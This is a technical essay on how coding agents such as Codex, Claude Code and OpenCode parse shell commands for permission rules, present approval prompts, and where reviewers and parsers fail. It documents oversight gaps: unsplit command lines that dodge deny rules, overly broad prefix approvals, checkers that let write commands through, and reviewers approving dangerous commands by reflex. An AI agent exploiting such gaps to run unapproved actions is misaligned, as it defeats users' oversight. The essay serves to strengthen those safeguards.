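**When Codex splits a line.** With tree-sitter, Codex parses the string that follows `bash -lc` and splits it only if it is a chain of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. This simplified version of the example qualifies:

```
find build -name old.tmp -delete && curl -fsS https://example.org/list.txt | sort -u
```

Codex turns it into three argument lists and checks each one:

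```
["find", "build", "-name", "old.tmp", "-delete"]
["curl", "-fsS", "https://example.org/list.txt"]
["sort", "-u"]
```

If the user has allowed `curl` and `sort` but not `find`, the rules do not approve the line.

The actual example does not qualify, because it contains the variable `$DIR` and the redirection `> list.txt`. Either would be enough to keep it in one piece. Substitutions, variable assignments, wildcards and control flow such as `if` and `for` have the same effect. Codex then applies the rules to a single invocation:

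```
["bash", "-lc", "find $DIR -name '*.tmp' ... > list.txt"]
```

The first word is now `bash`, so no rule for `find`, `curl` or `sort` matches. OpenAI describes this as conservative, which is true for allow rules, because permission to run `curl` cannot also permit a deletion in the same command. But a `forbidden` rule for `curl` does not match the example either, so the user depends on the sandbox to stop the download.

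Stopping at these features makes sense because expansion could change the arguments after Codex has compared them, and a redirection's target never appears among a program's arguments, where a prefix rule could match it.

When no rule matches a command, the outcome depends on the sandbox mode and the approval policy. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of 26 May 2026, describes the recommended Codex preset for version-controlled folders. Under this preset, commands can read files and write in the workspace without approval, but they need approval to write elsewhere or use the network. The workspace includes the current directory and temporary directories such as `/tmp`, but its `.git` directory stays read-only.

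With this preset and `DIR` set to `build`, Codex would ask about the example because of `curl`, not `-delete`. If the model requests network access in advance, the user sees the line before it runs. If the line first runs inside the sandbox, `find` deletes the files, `curl` fails without network access, and `sort` leaves `list.txt` empty, all before Codex asks the user. A user who wants to be asked before such changes can choose the `untrusted` policy, under which Codex runs only known-safe read operations without asking.

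Codex's sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux, which are existing mechanisms for restricting programs. On Windows, Codex has its own sandbox. Users can also send approval requests to a second language model instead of answering them, but this is off by default.

A user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. Adding a command to the allow list in Codex's terminal interface lasts longer, because Codex writes a rule to the user-level file `~/.codex/rules/default.rules`, which also applies to later runs in other projects. Codex may propose the command prefix that the rule allows, and OpenAI advises users to review it carefully. For example, `gh pr view` only displays information, but a rule for `gh` would also allow `gh repo delete`. Allowed commands run outside the sandbox, so an overly broad prefix lets unintended commands run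 without approval or the sandbox's limits on what they can access.

### Claude Code

Claude Code reads more of the shell's syntax before it applies its rules. The following describes Anthropic's permissions page for it as of 31 October 2026.

A rule such as `Bash(git log *)` contains command text in which `*` stands for anything. Claude Code splits a line at `&&`, `||`, `;`, `|`, `|&`, `&` and line breaks. An allow rule must cover every part that isn't read-only, but an ask or deny rule applies if it matches any part, including commands inside subshells, substitutions and loops. An ask rule for `git clean *` therefore makes Claude Code ask for approval before running `echo "$(git clean -f)"`.

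**Wrapper commands.** Claude Code removes a fixed set of wrappers, including `timeout`, `time`, `nice` and `nohup`, before it compares a command with the rules. A rule for `npm test *` therefore also matches `timeout 30 npm test`. Claude Code removes `xargs` only when it has no options. If a command starts with variable assignments, an allow rule ignores only those for a few variables that Anthropic considers safe, as in `NODE_ENV=test npm test`, while a deny rule ignores them for any variable.

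This set does not include `npx`, `docker exec` and `devbox run`, which start other programs inside a development environment. For these, Claude Code compares the whole command, including the wrapper, with the rules. Allowing `devbox run *` therefore allows every command that `devbox` can run. Anthropic recommends including the inner command in the rule, as in `devbox run npm test`. Prefix rules cannot approve commands run through `watch`, `flock` and a few similar wrappers.

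**Read-only commands.** `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find`, `wc` and the read-only forms of `git` are among the commands that normally run without a question. Users cannot edit this list, but they can add rules that ask about or deny particular commands. The exceptions show how much can depend on a detail:

| Command | Decision in Manual mode | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `wc -l src/*.py` | allow | every option of `wc` only reads |
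| `sort *.txt` | ask | a file name could look like an option that writes |
| `cd packages/api && ls` | allow | both parts only read, inside the working directory |
| `cd packages/api && git status` | ask | Git may run scripts that belong to the new directory |

Codex would not split `wc -l src/*.py` because of the asterisk, so an allow rule for `wc` would not apply. Claude Code can run the command without approval because it has some information about the options of `wc`.

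Claude Code splits the example line into `find`, `curl` and `sort`. `find` is on the read-only list, but the `-delete` option makes this command an exception, and even a rule that allows `find *` does not cover it. Anthropic uses almost the same command, `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete`, as an illustration. Users can normally approve a particular deletion by writing the full command as a rule, but that fails here because Claude Code treats the `*` in the rule as its own wildcard character.

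`curl` is not among the read-only commands that Anthropic lists, so it needs a rule. A rule allowing `curl https://example.org/ *` would not match, because `-fsS` comes before the address. Anthropic calls such restrictions on arguments fragile. Finally, Claude Code checks `list.txt` against its rules for editing files, as if the agent had written to the file directly, so permission to run `sort` is not enough to overwrite it.

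In Manual mode, the agent therefore asks the user to approve the example command, even if the user has allowed all three programs by prefix. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

**Lasting approvals.** If a person approves `git status && npm test` and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` needed no approval. It saves up to five rules per command line and stores them with the repository for future sessions. Claude Code doesn't offer this option when the prompt cannot show everything the new rule would permit. This keeps users from granting more than they have read, but they must answer the same prompt each time, as with `find` and `-delete`.

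Claude Code asks for approval when it cannot fully parse a command, instead of treating the command as read-only. It also asks about any command longer than 10,000 characters. Anthropic warns that ask and deny rules cover the usual form of a command and are not a security boundary around the program. It refers users to a sandbox, which they can enable separately, for limits that do not depend on the command's text.

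### OpenCode

OpenCode, an open-source agent, has more permissive defaults. In their July 2026 study of its source code, Barbaste and colleagues found that it allowed everything inside the project by default and asked for approval only in a few cases, such as access to `.env` files, which often hold passwords, or to paths outside the project. It had no operating-system sandbox and no list of dangerous commands.

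At that time, OpenCode parsed each command with tree-sitter grammars for Bash and PowerShell. For commands that handle files, it worked out which paths the arguments referred to. `cp report.txt ~/backup/` would therefore need approval if the backup directory lay outside the project, while `cp report.txt old.txt` would not. Such a check can determine little about where the unexpanded `$DIR` in the example points.

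When a person approves a command with "always", OpenCode saves the command's first few words followed by `*`, because the exact command might never occur again. A dictionary of about 130 entries determines how many words to keep.

To decide which commands an approval covers, OpenCode finds the longest entry in its list that matches the start of the command. Each entry has a number, which is how many words of the command to keep. `git commit -m "Fix typo"` matches the entry `git` with the number 2, so the approval covers `git commit *`. `npm run build --verbose` matches `npm run` with the number 3, so the approval covers `npm run build *`. Without the `npm run` entry, approving one project script could have approved all of them.

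A language model generated the dictionary from a prompt included in a code comment. As with explainshell's manual pages, the model ran in advance.

A word count is a crude measure, though. Choosing "always" for `git branch`, which lists branches, approves `git branch *`, which also covers `git branch -D old`, a command that deletes a branch. Options placed before the subcommand also cause trouble. For `git -C site status`, the same lookup keeps `git -C`, which sets the directory and could precede any Git subcommand. Claude Code avoids part of this problem by excluding `-delete` and similar options from prefix rules for `find`, but it needs a rule for each such case.

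In March 2026, OpenCode asked by default about directories outside the project, and an answer of "always" lasted until the end of the session. According to OpenCode's *Permissions* of 26 October, it no longer asks about paths outside the project unless the user adds a rule, and "always" creates a lasting rule for the project. A user who updated between those dates would see fewer questions and might not realize that a default had changed.

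OpenCode also changed its parser. On 26 October, tree-sitter was still the default and OpenCode's own shell scanner was experimental. By 25 November, according to OpenCode's *Permissions*, the built-in scanner handled Bash, Zsh, POSIX shell and PowerShell. If the scanner cannot safely analyse a command because of malformed syntax or dynamic evaluation, OpenCode returns an error and does not run the command. Presumably the agent then has to write the command differently. The person cannot approve the original command, which is safer than running it unread but could block an unusual command that the person wants.

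With the November defaults, the example could run without approval if the scanner accepts it. OpenCode suggests a stricter configuration that requires approval for every shell command except `git status` and `git diff`. Under that configuration, the example would need approval because `find`, `curl` and `sort` are not exempt.

### Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe

In February 2026, Google's *Policy engine* listed the usual three outcomes for a rule in Gemini CLI: allowing a tool call, denying it or requiring confirmation. A shell rule names a command prefix, such as `git status`, and has a priority number. *Policy engine* still used this format in August.

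Barbaste and colleagues found four approval modes in the July 2026 version of Gemini CLI. The default mode opens an approval dialog for tool calls. A planning mode permits only reading, a third mode automatically approves file edits but still requires approval for shell commands, and the last automatically approves everything. Gemini CLI can also apply a sandbox with limits on files, network hosts and environment variables.

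According to the same study, Mistral Vibe, from the French company Mistral, has no operating-system sandbox and relies on rules and on asking the user. Each tool has a general setting of always, ask or never. A built-in list approves read-only commands such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep`. If a user chooses "always allow", that choice persists across sessions. Users can also add scripts that deny a tool call, or change it before the permission check.

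Location affects approval more in Vibe than in current versions of OpenCode. In May 2026, Mistral documented that Vibe asks for approval before a tool reads, writes or runs a command outside the working directory, and before it opens an `.env` file even if the tool is set to "always". Vibe skips both checks for paths the user has added to the tool's allowlist, and for all paths if the user has chosen to approve every tool call automatically.

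### The five checkers side by side

Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, names the parsers of Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe as of November 2026. Both are builds of tree-sitter-bash.

| Agent and date | Parser | Unit of decision | Syntax it cannot read | Operating-system sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, May–June 2026 | tree-sitter | simple command in the plain subset, otherwise the whole script | keeps the script in one piece | on by default |
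| Claude Code, October 2026 | analysis that splits at shell operators | simple command, with a separate check of redirection targets | asks | optional |
| OpenCode, November 2026 | its own scanner, tree-sitter until the autumn | simple command | returns an error | none in July 2026 |
| Gemini CLI, July–November 2026 | tree-sitter-bash | command, by prefix | unknown | available |
| Mistral Vibe, May–November 2026 | tree-sitter-bash | command, by prefix | unknown | none in July 2026 |

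Coding agents' parsers are more alike than their approval decisions. Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe all use tree-sitter, as OpenCode did until recently, but Codex deliberately ignores most of what the parser can recognise.

### How often checkers stop harmless commands

To measure how often checkers hold back harmless commands, Li gave several agents the same policy. It allowed only 18 programs for inspecting files and the system, such as `ls`, `grep` and `sort`, six read-only Git subcommands, and restricted forms of `find` and `sed`.

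Li then tested each checker on two groups of commands. The first group began with 184 read-only commands. Li removed 20 fragments that could not run alone and three commands with options that exist only on macOS, leaving 161. The second group had 316 commands that do more than read.

| Agent | Read-only commands held back, of 161 | Other commands let through, of 316 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex 0.171.0 | 37 (22.98%) | 2 |
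| Mistral Vibe 3.1.4 | 28 (17.39%) | 2 |
| Gemini CLI 0.70.0 | 6 (3.73%) | 39 |
| OpenCode, development version | 4 (2.48%) | 48 |

Neither column is enough to compare the agents. Codex and Mistral Vibe hold back many harmless commands but let almost no harmful ones through, while Gemini CLI and OpenCode do the reverse.

Codex's figure probably results directly from its plain subset. Ordinary read-only commands often contain a wildcard or a variable, and even one keeps Codex from applying the rule that would have allowed the command. A checker that parses more syntax can recognise more harmless commands, but it also has to judge each additional construct correctly.

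Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, 900 of which only read. At Li's rates, Codex's checker would hold back about 207 of the read-only commands and let through fewer than one of the other 100. Gemini CLI's checker would hold back about 34 and let through about 12. The 900/100 split is invented, and an agent's everyday commands may differ from those in the test. Not all 12 commands would do damage, since creating a new file is enough to put a command in the second group, but each would make an unapproved change under a policy meant to allow only reading.

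In Codex's usual preset, a command that matches no rule can still run inside the sandbox without approval, so the user is not asked about all 37 commands in the table. This is partly why Codex can use strict rules. Wrongly allowing a command is riskier in OpenCode, which has no sandbox, because the command takes effect on the user's files immediately.

An agent can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Mistral Vibe wrongly let through as many commands as Codex but held back nine fewer harmless ones, so Codex's extra caution had no benefit on this test. Claude Code also tries to reduce needless questions without allowing more changes, by treating `wc -l src/*.py` and `sort *.txt` differently, but Li did not test Claude Code, so there is no comparable measure of its success.

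## What the reviewer sees in the approval prompt

When a checker returns "ask", the harness must present the decision to a person in a few lines of text. Claude Code's prompt for `npm test`, which Anthropic reproduces, shows the title "Bash command", the description "Run the test suite", the command itself, and the line "This command requires approval". The possible answers appear below and include yes, yes for this and later `npm test` commands, and no.

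These lines don't all have the same author. A prompt can contain four kinds of text about a command:

| Text | Who or what writes it | Possible text for the example command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| raw command | the agent's model | the line itself |
| parsed summary | fixed rules in the harness | "deletes files, overwrites `list.txt`, contacts example.org" |
| reason from a rule | the person who wrote the rule | "Ask before any download" |
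| description | a language model | "Delete temporary files and update the list" |

The shell receives only the raw command. If the summary, reason or description is wrong, the command still does whatever its own text specifies.

### Codex's display labels

Codex has a module called `parse_command` that turns commands into short labels. According to *parse command*, a copy of its source and change history, OpenAI introduced this parsing in August 2025 to format commands "more nicely in the UI". docs.rs' *codex-protocol 0.63.0*, which reproduces the source of Codex's shared data types, lists four labels:

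| Label | Details it can hold besides the command text | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `Read` | file name and path | `sed -n 1,20p names.txt` |
| `ListFiles` | path | `tree src` |
| `Search` | search text and path | `grep TODO notes.txt` |
| `Unknown` | none | `npm test` |

Every label keeps the command text, so the interface can still display it. The summary has no field for options, so it loses detail. `grep TODO notes.txt` and `grep -v TODO notes.txt` would both become a search for "TODO" in `notes.txt`, although the second prints the lines that do not contain the word. A comment in the code describes the path of a `Read` as "best effort". The path is absolute where possible, and otherwise the interface has to resolve it against the directory where the command will run.

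AGCodex, a project derived from Codex, uses more labels internally. Its source in docs.rs' *parse command.rs* includes `Noop`, for example, and converts the internal labels to a simpler set before passing them on. A comment in AGCodex's *Module parse_command*, also on docs.rs, begins "DO NOT REVIEW THIS CODE BY HAND". According to the comment, the parsing code is complex, and developers should add tests and let Codex fix the code. The parser still derives labels mechanically, so the same command always gets the same label. But if a model maintains the rules and people read only the tests, a wrong rule can remain until someone tests a command that exposes it.

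OpenAI has since extended the labels to more programs, including `git grep`, `du` and `tree`, through Ahmed Ibrahim's change in *codex rs*. The change also labels `find` as `ListFiles` when it has no search text, so `find build -type f -delete` would appear as a file listing unless another check catches `-delete`. None of the four labels means "deletes", so the best available label for this command is `Unknown`.

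The example command is also `Unknown`, because `curl` doesn't read, list or search local files and one unknown part makes the whole line unknown. The labels are useful for following an agent while it explores a project but much less useful for approvals, because the commands that most need a decision get no summary.

### Reasons attached to rules

A Codex rule can include a `justification`, a short text by whoever wrote the rule, usually the user or an administrator. OpenAI says Codex may display it in approval prompts and rejection messages. For a rule that forbids a command, OpenAI recommends suggesting an alternative, such as `rg` instead of `grep`.

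A rule's justification can give a reviewer information that is in neither the command nor the manual. A company might attach "Download only from our own mirror" to its rule for `curl`, and a reviewer who saw `example.org` in the command would know to reject it. But the rule's author writes the justification once for all `curl` commands, so it can't include the address in a particular one. It can also add little to the approval prompt, as with OpenAI's sample justification, "Viewing PRs is allowed with approval".

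A justification also appears only if its rule matches. Codex does not split the example command, so a rule for `curl` does not match, and the reviewer would not see the company's policy on downloads.

According to Anthropic, when a hook (a script that checks tool calls) requires confirmation, Claude Code's prompt shows whether the hook comes from the settings, a plugin or a skill. A reviewer who doesn't understand why confirmation is required can look for the hook there.

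### Descriptions written by a model

The agent's model supplies a description like "Run the test suite" together with the command. A description can state the command's purpose, which a parser cannot derive from the command's text. However, the same model also chose the command, so both can reflect the same mistake. If the model is working from the false premise that `DIR` contains `build`, it may describe the example command to the reviewer as "Delete temporary build files".

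Anthropic withholds the agent's descriptions of its commands from the auto mode classifier, the language model that reviews commands in a person's place. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's prose, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. People may react differently, but they read the description just above the command, so the prompt should at least label it as the agent's own account.

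Claude Code used to offer a second explanation of the command, generated by a model, when the reviewer pressed Ctrl+E at a Bash or PowerShell prompt. Because it appeared only on request, it did not lengthen every prompt. Anthropic documents its removal in version 2.1.257, which *Claude Code v2.1.252 to v2.1.258 Key Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) dates to 1 September 2026. Neither source gives a reason for the removal.

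At least some users want such a feature. On the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a user posted a request titled *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*. The user wants the explanation to cover what each argument does, in which order the steps run, why the agent proposed the command and what could go wrong, preferably with risky patterns highlighted. A tool could get most of this from manual pages, the syntax tree and fixed warnings, and only the agent's reason for proposing the command has to come from a model.

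### A prompt for the example command

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a report of a command's effects, designed for a language model that approves or blocks commands. The effects come from a trial run, but two features of the layout would also suit a parser's output and a human reader. Each effect appears with its source, and the notes about uncertainty stay in even when the report has to be shortened.

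Suppose that the shell is in `/home/kim/site` and the harness does not know the value of `DIR`. A mechanically derived prompt for the example could look like this:

```
Allow this command?

DELETES     files and empty directories whose names end in .tmp
            where: below DIR, value UNKNOWN
            if DIR is empty: below /home/kim/site
            from:  find $DIR -name '*.tmp' -delete

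OVERWRITES  /home/kim/site/list.txt, if find succeeds
            old contents are lost even if the download fails
            from:  > list.txt

CONTACTS    example.org, if find succeeds
            from:  curl -fsS https://example.org/list.txt

Full command:
find $DIR -name '*.tmp' -delete && curl -fsS https://example.org/list.txt | sort -u > list.txt

Agent's description (not checked):
Delete temporary files and update the list

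[Allow once]   [Reject]   [Reject with comment]
```

Everything above the full command comes from the syntax tree, the current directory and a few fixed rules. For example, "if find succeeds" comes from the `&&` node, and the line about an empty `DIR` comes from a rule for GNU `find`.

The prompt puts effects first, so a reviewer who reads only the first line learns about the deletion, which is the hardest effect to undo. However, the prompt doesn't follow the order of execution, since the shell contacts the server before `sort` writes the new list. A list of effects also looks complete even when the tool has missed one. If the command contained a program that the tool doesn't know, such as `./deploy.sh`, the prompt would need an extra entry reading "UNKNOWN EFFECTS, from: ./deploy.sh".

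The `from` lines let a reviewer check each claim against the words in the command that produced it. They add only three lines here but would be unmanageable for a fifty-line script. A graphical interface could highlight the words in the full command instead.

**Unknown values.** Without the word "UNKNOWN", a reviewer might assume that `DIR` is the build directory. But if the prompt marked every unknown, reviewers would soon learn to ignore the word, because variables are common in harmless commands. In `echo $USER`, the variable changes only what appears on the screen, so the prompt can leave it unmarked. A tool should mark the unknowns that determine which file a command deletes or overwrites, or which server it contacts. Similarly, Anthropic says that since July 2026 its auto mode has asked before running `rm -rf` on a variable it cannot resolve from context.

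The reviewer can often remove the unknown by rejecting the command with a comment such as "write out the directory name". Claude Code sends the comment to the agent as the reason for the denial, and the agent continues working. If the agent then proposes `find build`, the prompt can name the directory.

Showing the full command protects the reviewer from mistakes in the summary, but only if the command fits on the screen. Claude Code lets users approve recently blocked calls from a list. Since 30 October 2026, it has refused such an approval if the user can't read the whole call, even if only because the terminal window is too short. The same rule would make sense for any approval prompt.

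The main drawback of this layout is its length. A person who answers fifty prompts a day won't read twenty lines each time, so a tool should probably use this layout only for commands that delete, overwrite or send something, and show one line for the rest.

### How carefully people review commands

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's post on building auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

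A high approval rate alone can't establish that reviewers approve commands without reading them. If 97 of 100 proposed commands are harmless, a reviewer who reads every word will also approve 97%. To find out whether reviewers notice harmful commands, researchers have to include some in the test and record how many the reviewers reject.

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands in permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

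Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, since people don't forget how the shell works during a session. But each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the figures compare different people. Some of the drop could be because those who got through 50 prompts were clicking faster from the start.

Fatigue explains only part of the result, because 83% of the testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may not have read it, may not have understood it, or may have assumed that nothing could do harm in a test environment. People probably take more care with their own files. Anthropic also published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. Still, 13.6% is so low that careful reading can't have been common.

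Data from real use are consistent with this. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work may account for some of the gap.

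Many commands no longer reach a human reviewer. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August. Auto mode returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. The remaining prompts may therefore be rarer and riskier than those in the study, which would make a good explanation more valuable.

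### Testing explanations on reviewers

Anthropic's study does not compare prompts with and without an explanation, so it gives no evidence about parser-based ones. A similar experiment could, if it randomly assigned testers to four versions of the prompt:

| Version | What the tester sees |
| --- | --- |
| A | the raw command |
| B | the raw command and the agent's description |
| C | the raw command and the mechanically derived effects |
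| D | the raw command, the effects and the agent's description |

Each tester would get one dangerous command and one harmless counterpart, the kind of pair Wu and colleagues use to test automated approvers. If the task involves cleaning up a build directory, the harmless command could be `find build -name '*.tmp' -delete` and the dangerous one `find . -name '*.ts' -delete`, which deletes the project's TypeScript source files. Both get the label "delete", so a tester who rejects everything with that label would catch the dangerous command but also reject the harmless one. The experiment therefore has to count decisions on both commands.

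The number of prompts before the dangerous one should also be random, say 5 or 60, to separate fatigue from differences between people. Afterwards, the researchers could ask testers which files the command would have deleted, to distinguish those who understood the command but approved it anyway from those who didn't understand it.

With about 190 testers per version, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of commands caught from 13.6% to 25%, at the usual 5% significance level. Testing four versions would take about 760 people, fewer than Anthropic hired.

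Another group of testers should see summaries that deliberately omit something, such as a "DELETES" entry. If they catch fewer dangerous commands than testers who see only the raw command, they are relying on the summary instead of reading the command, which makes every omission in the tool's tables more dangerous.

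## What a parser cannot tell from the text

A command's effects depend on its text and on the state in which it runs, but a parser has only the text. In the example command, the state determines which files `find` deletes and what is lost when the shell empties `list.txt`.

Part of that state, such as the variables and the current directory, belongs to the shell. The rest, such as the files on disk, the installed programs and the servers a command contacts, is outside the shell but matters just as much.

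A tool can find some of the missing facts elsewhere in the command line and others by inspecting the machine. It has to report the rest as unknown, and should preferably state the limits of what the unknown part can change. An unknown file name in an `rm` command leaves less uncertainty than an unknown program.

### Variables

The tree contains the name of the variable `$DIR`, its position among the arguments and any quotation marks around it. It doesn't contain the variable's value or, because `$DIR` is unquoted, the number of arguments `find` will receive.

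Static analysis can supply the value if the same text assigns it:

```
DIR=build; find $DIR -name '*.tmp' -delete
```

A tool can explain this as a deletion below `build`. Without the semicolon, that explanation would be wrong:

```
DIR=build find $DIR -name '*.tmp' -delete
```

The assignment is now part of the `find` command. According to The Open Group, the shell expands the words of a simple command before carrying out the assignments that precede them. `$DIR` therefore takes whatever value `DIR` had earlier, and `find` receives `DIR=build` only as an environment variable, which it ignores. The parse tree does show the difference, because the assignment is a separate command in one line and belongs to the `find` node in the other. A tool that searches the text for `DIR=` would miss this difference.

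An assignment can also disappear before the next command. The shell runs `(DIR=build)` in a copy of itself, called a subshell, and the value is lost when the subshell ends. For `head -n 1 dirs.txt | read DIR`, the standard lets each shell choose whether to run `read` in a subshell. Bash normally does, so `DIR` keeps its old value, while zsh stores the new value. If a script sets `DIR` to `build` in one branch of an `if` and to `dist` in the other, a tool can list both values.

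When nothing in the text sets `DIR`, its value usually comes from the environment that the shell receives at startup. If the agent keeps a shell session open, an earlier command may have set it. The harness can look up the value in either case if it queries the shell that will run the command. A tool without that access can write "below the directory in `DIR`, which this command does not set", and explain what happens if `DIR` is empty.

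A variable can even stand where the program's name should be. Installation scripts often contain lines like this one:

```
$SUDO apt update
```

Some scripts set `SUDO` to `sudo` for ordinary users, leave it empty for the administrator, and then run `$SUDO apt update`. Under The Open Group's rules, if the first word expands to nothing, the next word becomes the command name. The shell runs either `sudo` or `apt`, but the parser's tree records the command name as `$SUDO`. A tool that looks up that name in a table finds no entry. It could still explain both cases with "runs `apt update`, through the program in `SUDO` if that is set".

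The shell recognises operators before it expands variables, so a `|` or `&&` inside a variable's value is ordinary text. An unquoted `$DIR` can add arguments to `find`, including options, but it can't make the shell run a fourth command. In double quotes, `$DIR` supplies exactly one argument. A tool can rely on these limits whatever the value of `DIR`.

### Wildcards

The parse tree for `rm *.log` contains the pattern but not the names of the files that match it. An unquoted variable can also expand to a value containing a wildcard that does not appear in the text.

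The standard's matching rules still allow a fairly precise explanation. An asterisk does not match a slash, so `*.log` covers only the current directory. It also does not match a dot at the beginning of a name, so `rm` does not delete `.debug.log`. If no file matches, the shell passes the pattern on unchanged, and `rm` reports that `*.log` does not exist. Bash has options that change the last two rules, but they are off by default.

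A harness with access to the directory can do better and list the matching files. The list is accurate only if the directory stays the same until the command runs, and sometimes the command line itself changes it:

```
npm run build && rm dist/*.map
```

When a command line runs a build and then `rm dist/*.map`, the build usually creates the files that `rm` deletes. Before the build, `dist` may be empty or contain last week's files, so a list made then would mislead the reviewer about what `rm` will delete. Describing the pattern is more accurate: "when `rm` starts, deletes every file in `dist` whose name ends in `.map`". A reasonable rule would be to list file names only if no earlier command in the line could have changed the directory's contents.

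The number of matches can also change what a command does. Suppose that someone types `cp *.txt` and forgets the destination:

| Matching files | Result of `cp *.txt` |
| --- | --- |
| `notes.txt` | error, because the destination is missing |
| `notes.txt` and `todo.txt` | overwrites `todo.txt` with a copy of `notes.txt` |
| three ordinary files | error, because the last one is not a directory |

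The parse tree is the same in all three cases, with `cp` and one argument. A word-by-word explanation would describe a copy without mentioning that a file might be lost. A tool could warn when a single wildcard has to supply both the source and the destination for `cp` or `mv`.

### Command substitution

A command substitution has two unknowns that a tool should treat separately, namely what the inner command does and what it prints. Here is an everyday example:

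```
tar -czf "backup-$(date +%F).tar.gz" site
```

The parse tree contains `date +%F` as a complete command, so a tool can explain and label it like any other, but the tree doesn't contain the command's output. A fixed rule can supply the output's format (year, month and day). The tool can then write "creates or overwrites a file such as `backup-2026-10-07.tar.gz`", which is all a reviewer needs.

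Sometimes the text of a command substitution determines its output. `$(dirname src/app/main.py)` always gives `src/app`. But in `kill $(cat server.pid)`, the process to stop depends on a number in a file. A parser can tell that the command will try to stop a process, but not whether that process is the development server or another one that has since received the same number. A harness could read `server.pid`, look up the process and show its name.

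The tool should not run every inner command in advance to insert its result. For example, `$(mktemp -d)` creates a new temporary directory each time. Running it for the explanation would change the disk before anyone had approved the command, and the real run would produce a different name. Running an inner command in advance is reasonable when it only reads, as `cat server.pid` does.

The output of a command substitution has much the same limits as a variable's value. The Open Group specifies that the shell does not substitute variables or commands that appear in the output, and the output cannot introduce operators. But if the substitution is not in double quotes, the shell splits the output into words and matches any wildcards in it. If `old.txt` contains the line `*.log`, then `rm $(cat old.txt)` deletes every matching log file.

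### eval

`eval` removes these limits. It joins its arguments with spaces, and the shell then splits, parses and runs the result as a new command line. A value that passes through `eval` can therefore supply operators, redirections and whole commands. The most familiar use is probably this one:

```
eval "$(ssh-agent -s)"
```

In `eval "$(ssh-agent -s)"`, `ssh-agent` starts a background program that holds keys for SSH connections and prints shell commands that set variables. `eval` runs those commands so that later commands can find the background program. The parse tree contains `eval`, with `ssh-agent -s` inside its argument, but none of the commands that `eval` will run.

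If the argument is constant, as in `eval 'cd site && ls'`, a tool can parse the string just as it would for `bash -c`. If it is not constant, static analysis generally has to assume that any effect is possible. For a well-known program such as `ssh-agent`, a tool could add what the manual documents:

```
RUNS    shell commands printed by ssh-agent -s
        normally: sets variables for SSH
        the commands themselves are not in this text
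```

The word "normally" is important here, because the line about variables describes the usual output of `ssh-agent` and does not follow from the command.

`eval` also affects the explanation of everything after it, since it runs in the current shell and can change variables, functions and the current directory. Suppose a script sets `DIR=build`, runs `eval` on unknown text, then runs `find $DIR`. A tool can determine the value of `DIR` before the `eval`, but must treat it as unknown when explaining `find`. The built-in `.` (also called `source` in Bash) similarly runs the contents of a file in the current shell. Its effects are easier to determine, because the file normally exists before the command runs and a tool can parse it.

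### Aliases and functions

With variables, wildcards and substitutions, the parser gets the structure of the line right and lacks only values. An alias can make the structure wrong, because the shell replaces the alias before it parses the command. Suppose that a user has this definition:

```
alias build='cd site && make'
```

For the command `build clean`, a parser that doesn't know the alias returns a single simple command:

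- simple command
  - name: `build`
  - argument: `clean`

The shell parses something else:

- list joined by `&&`
  - simple command
    - name: `cd`
    - argument: `site`
  - simple command
    - name: `make`
    - argument: `clean`

The parser reports no error because `build clean` is valid input either way. A tool that used the wrong parse tree would miss the change of directory and the call to `make`.

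Even with a list of aliases, a tool would have to follow some awkward rules. If an alias ends in a space, the shell also checks the next word for an alias. Some people define `alias sudo='sudo '` so that their other aliases work after `sudo`. Bash also reads at least one complete line before it runs any of it, according to GNU, so a new alias takes effect only on the next line. In `alias ll='ls -l'; ll`, the shell does not replace `ll`.

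Aliases seldom affect coding agents, because non-interactive Bash does not expand them by default. The Open Group's *alias* (2024) specifies that a definition applies to the current shell and its subshells but not to programs that the shell starts, so a new shell doesn't inherit it. A harness that keeps an interactive session open could run `alias`, which prints the current definitions, and apply them before parsing. Switching alias expansion off would be simpler. Adding "unless `build` is an alias" to every prompt would make the prompts longer but no more useful.

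Functions leave the tree correct but conceal what a name does. Suppose that `mkcd` is a user's function that creates a directory and enters it:

```
mkcd reports && sort -u ../names.txt > list.txt
```

According to GNU's *Shell Functions*, Bash runs a function in the calling shell without starting a new process. `mkcd` can therefore change the current directory for the rest of the line, so `list.txt` ends up in `reports`. A separate program couldn't do this, because it has its own current directory. A tool that treated `mkcd` as an unknown program might report that the command writes `list.txt` in the directory where the line started.

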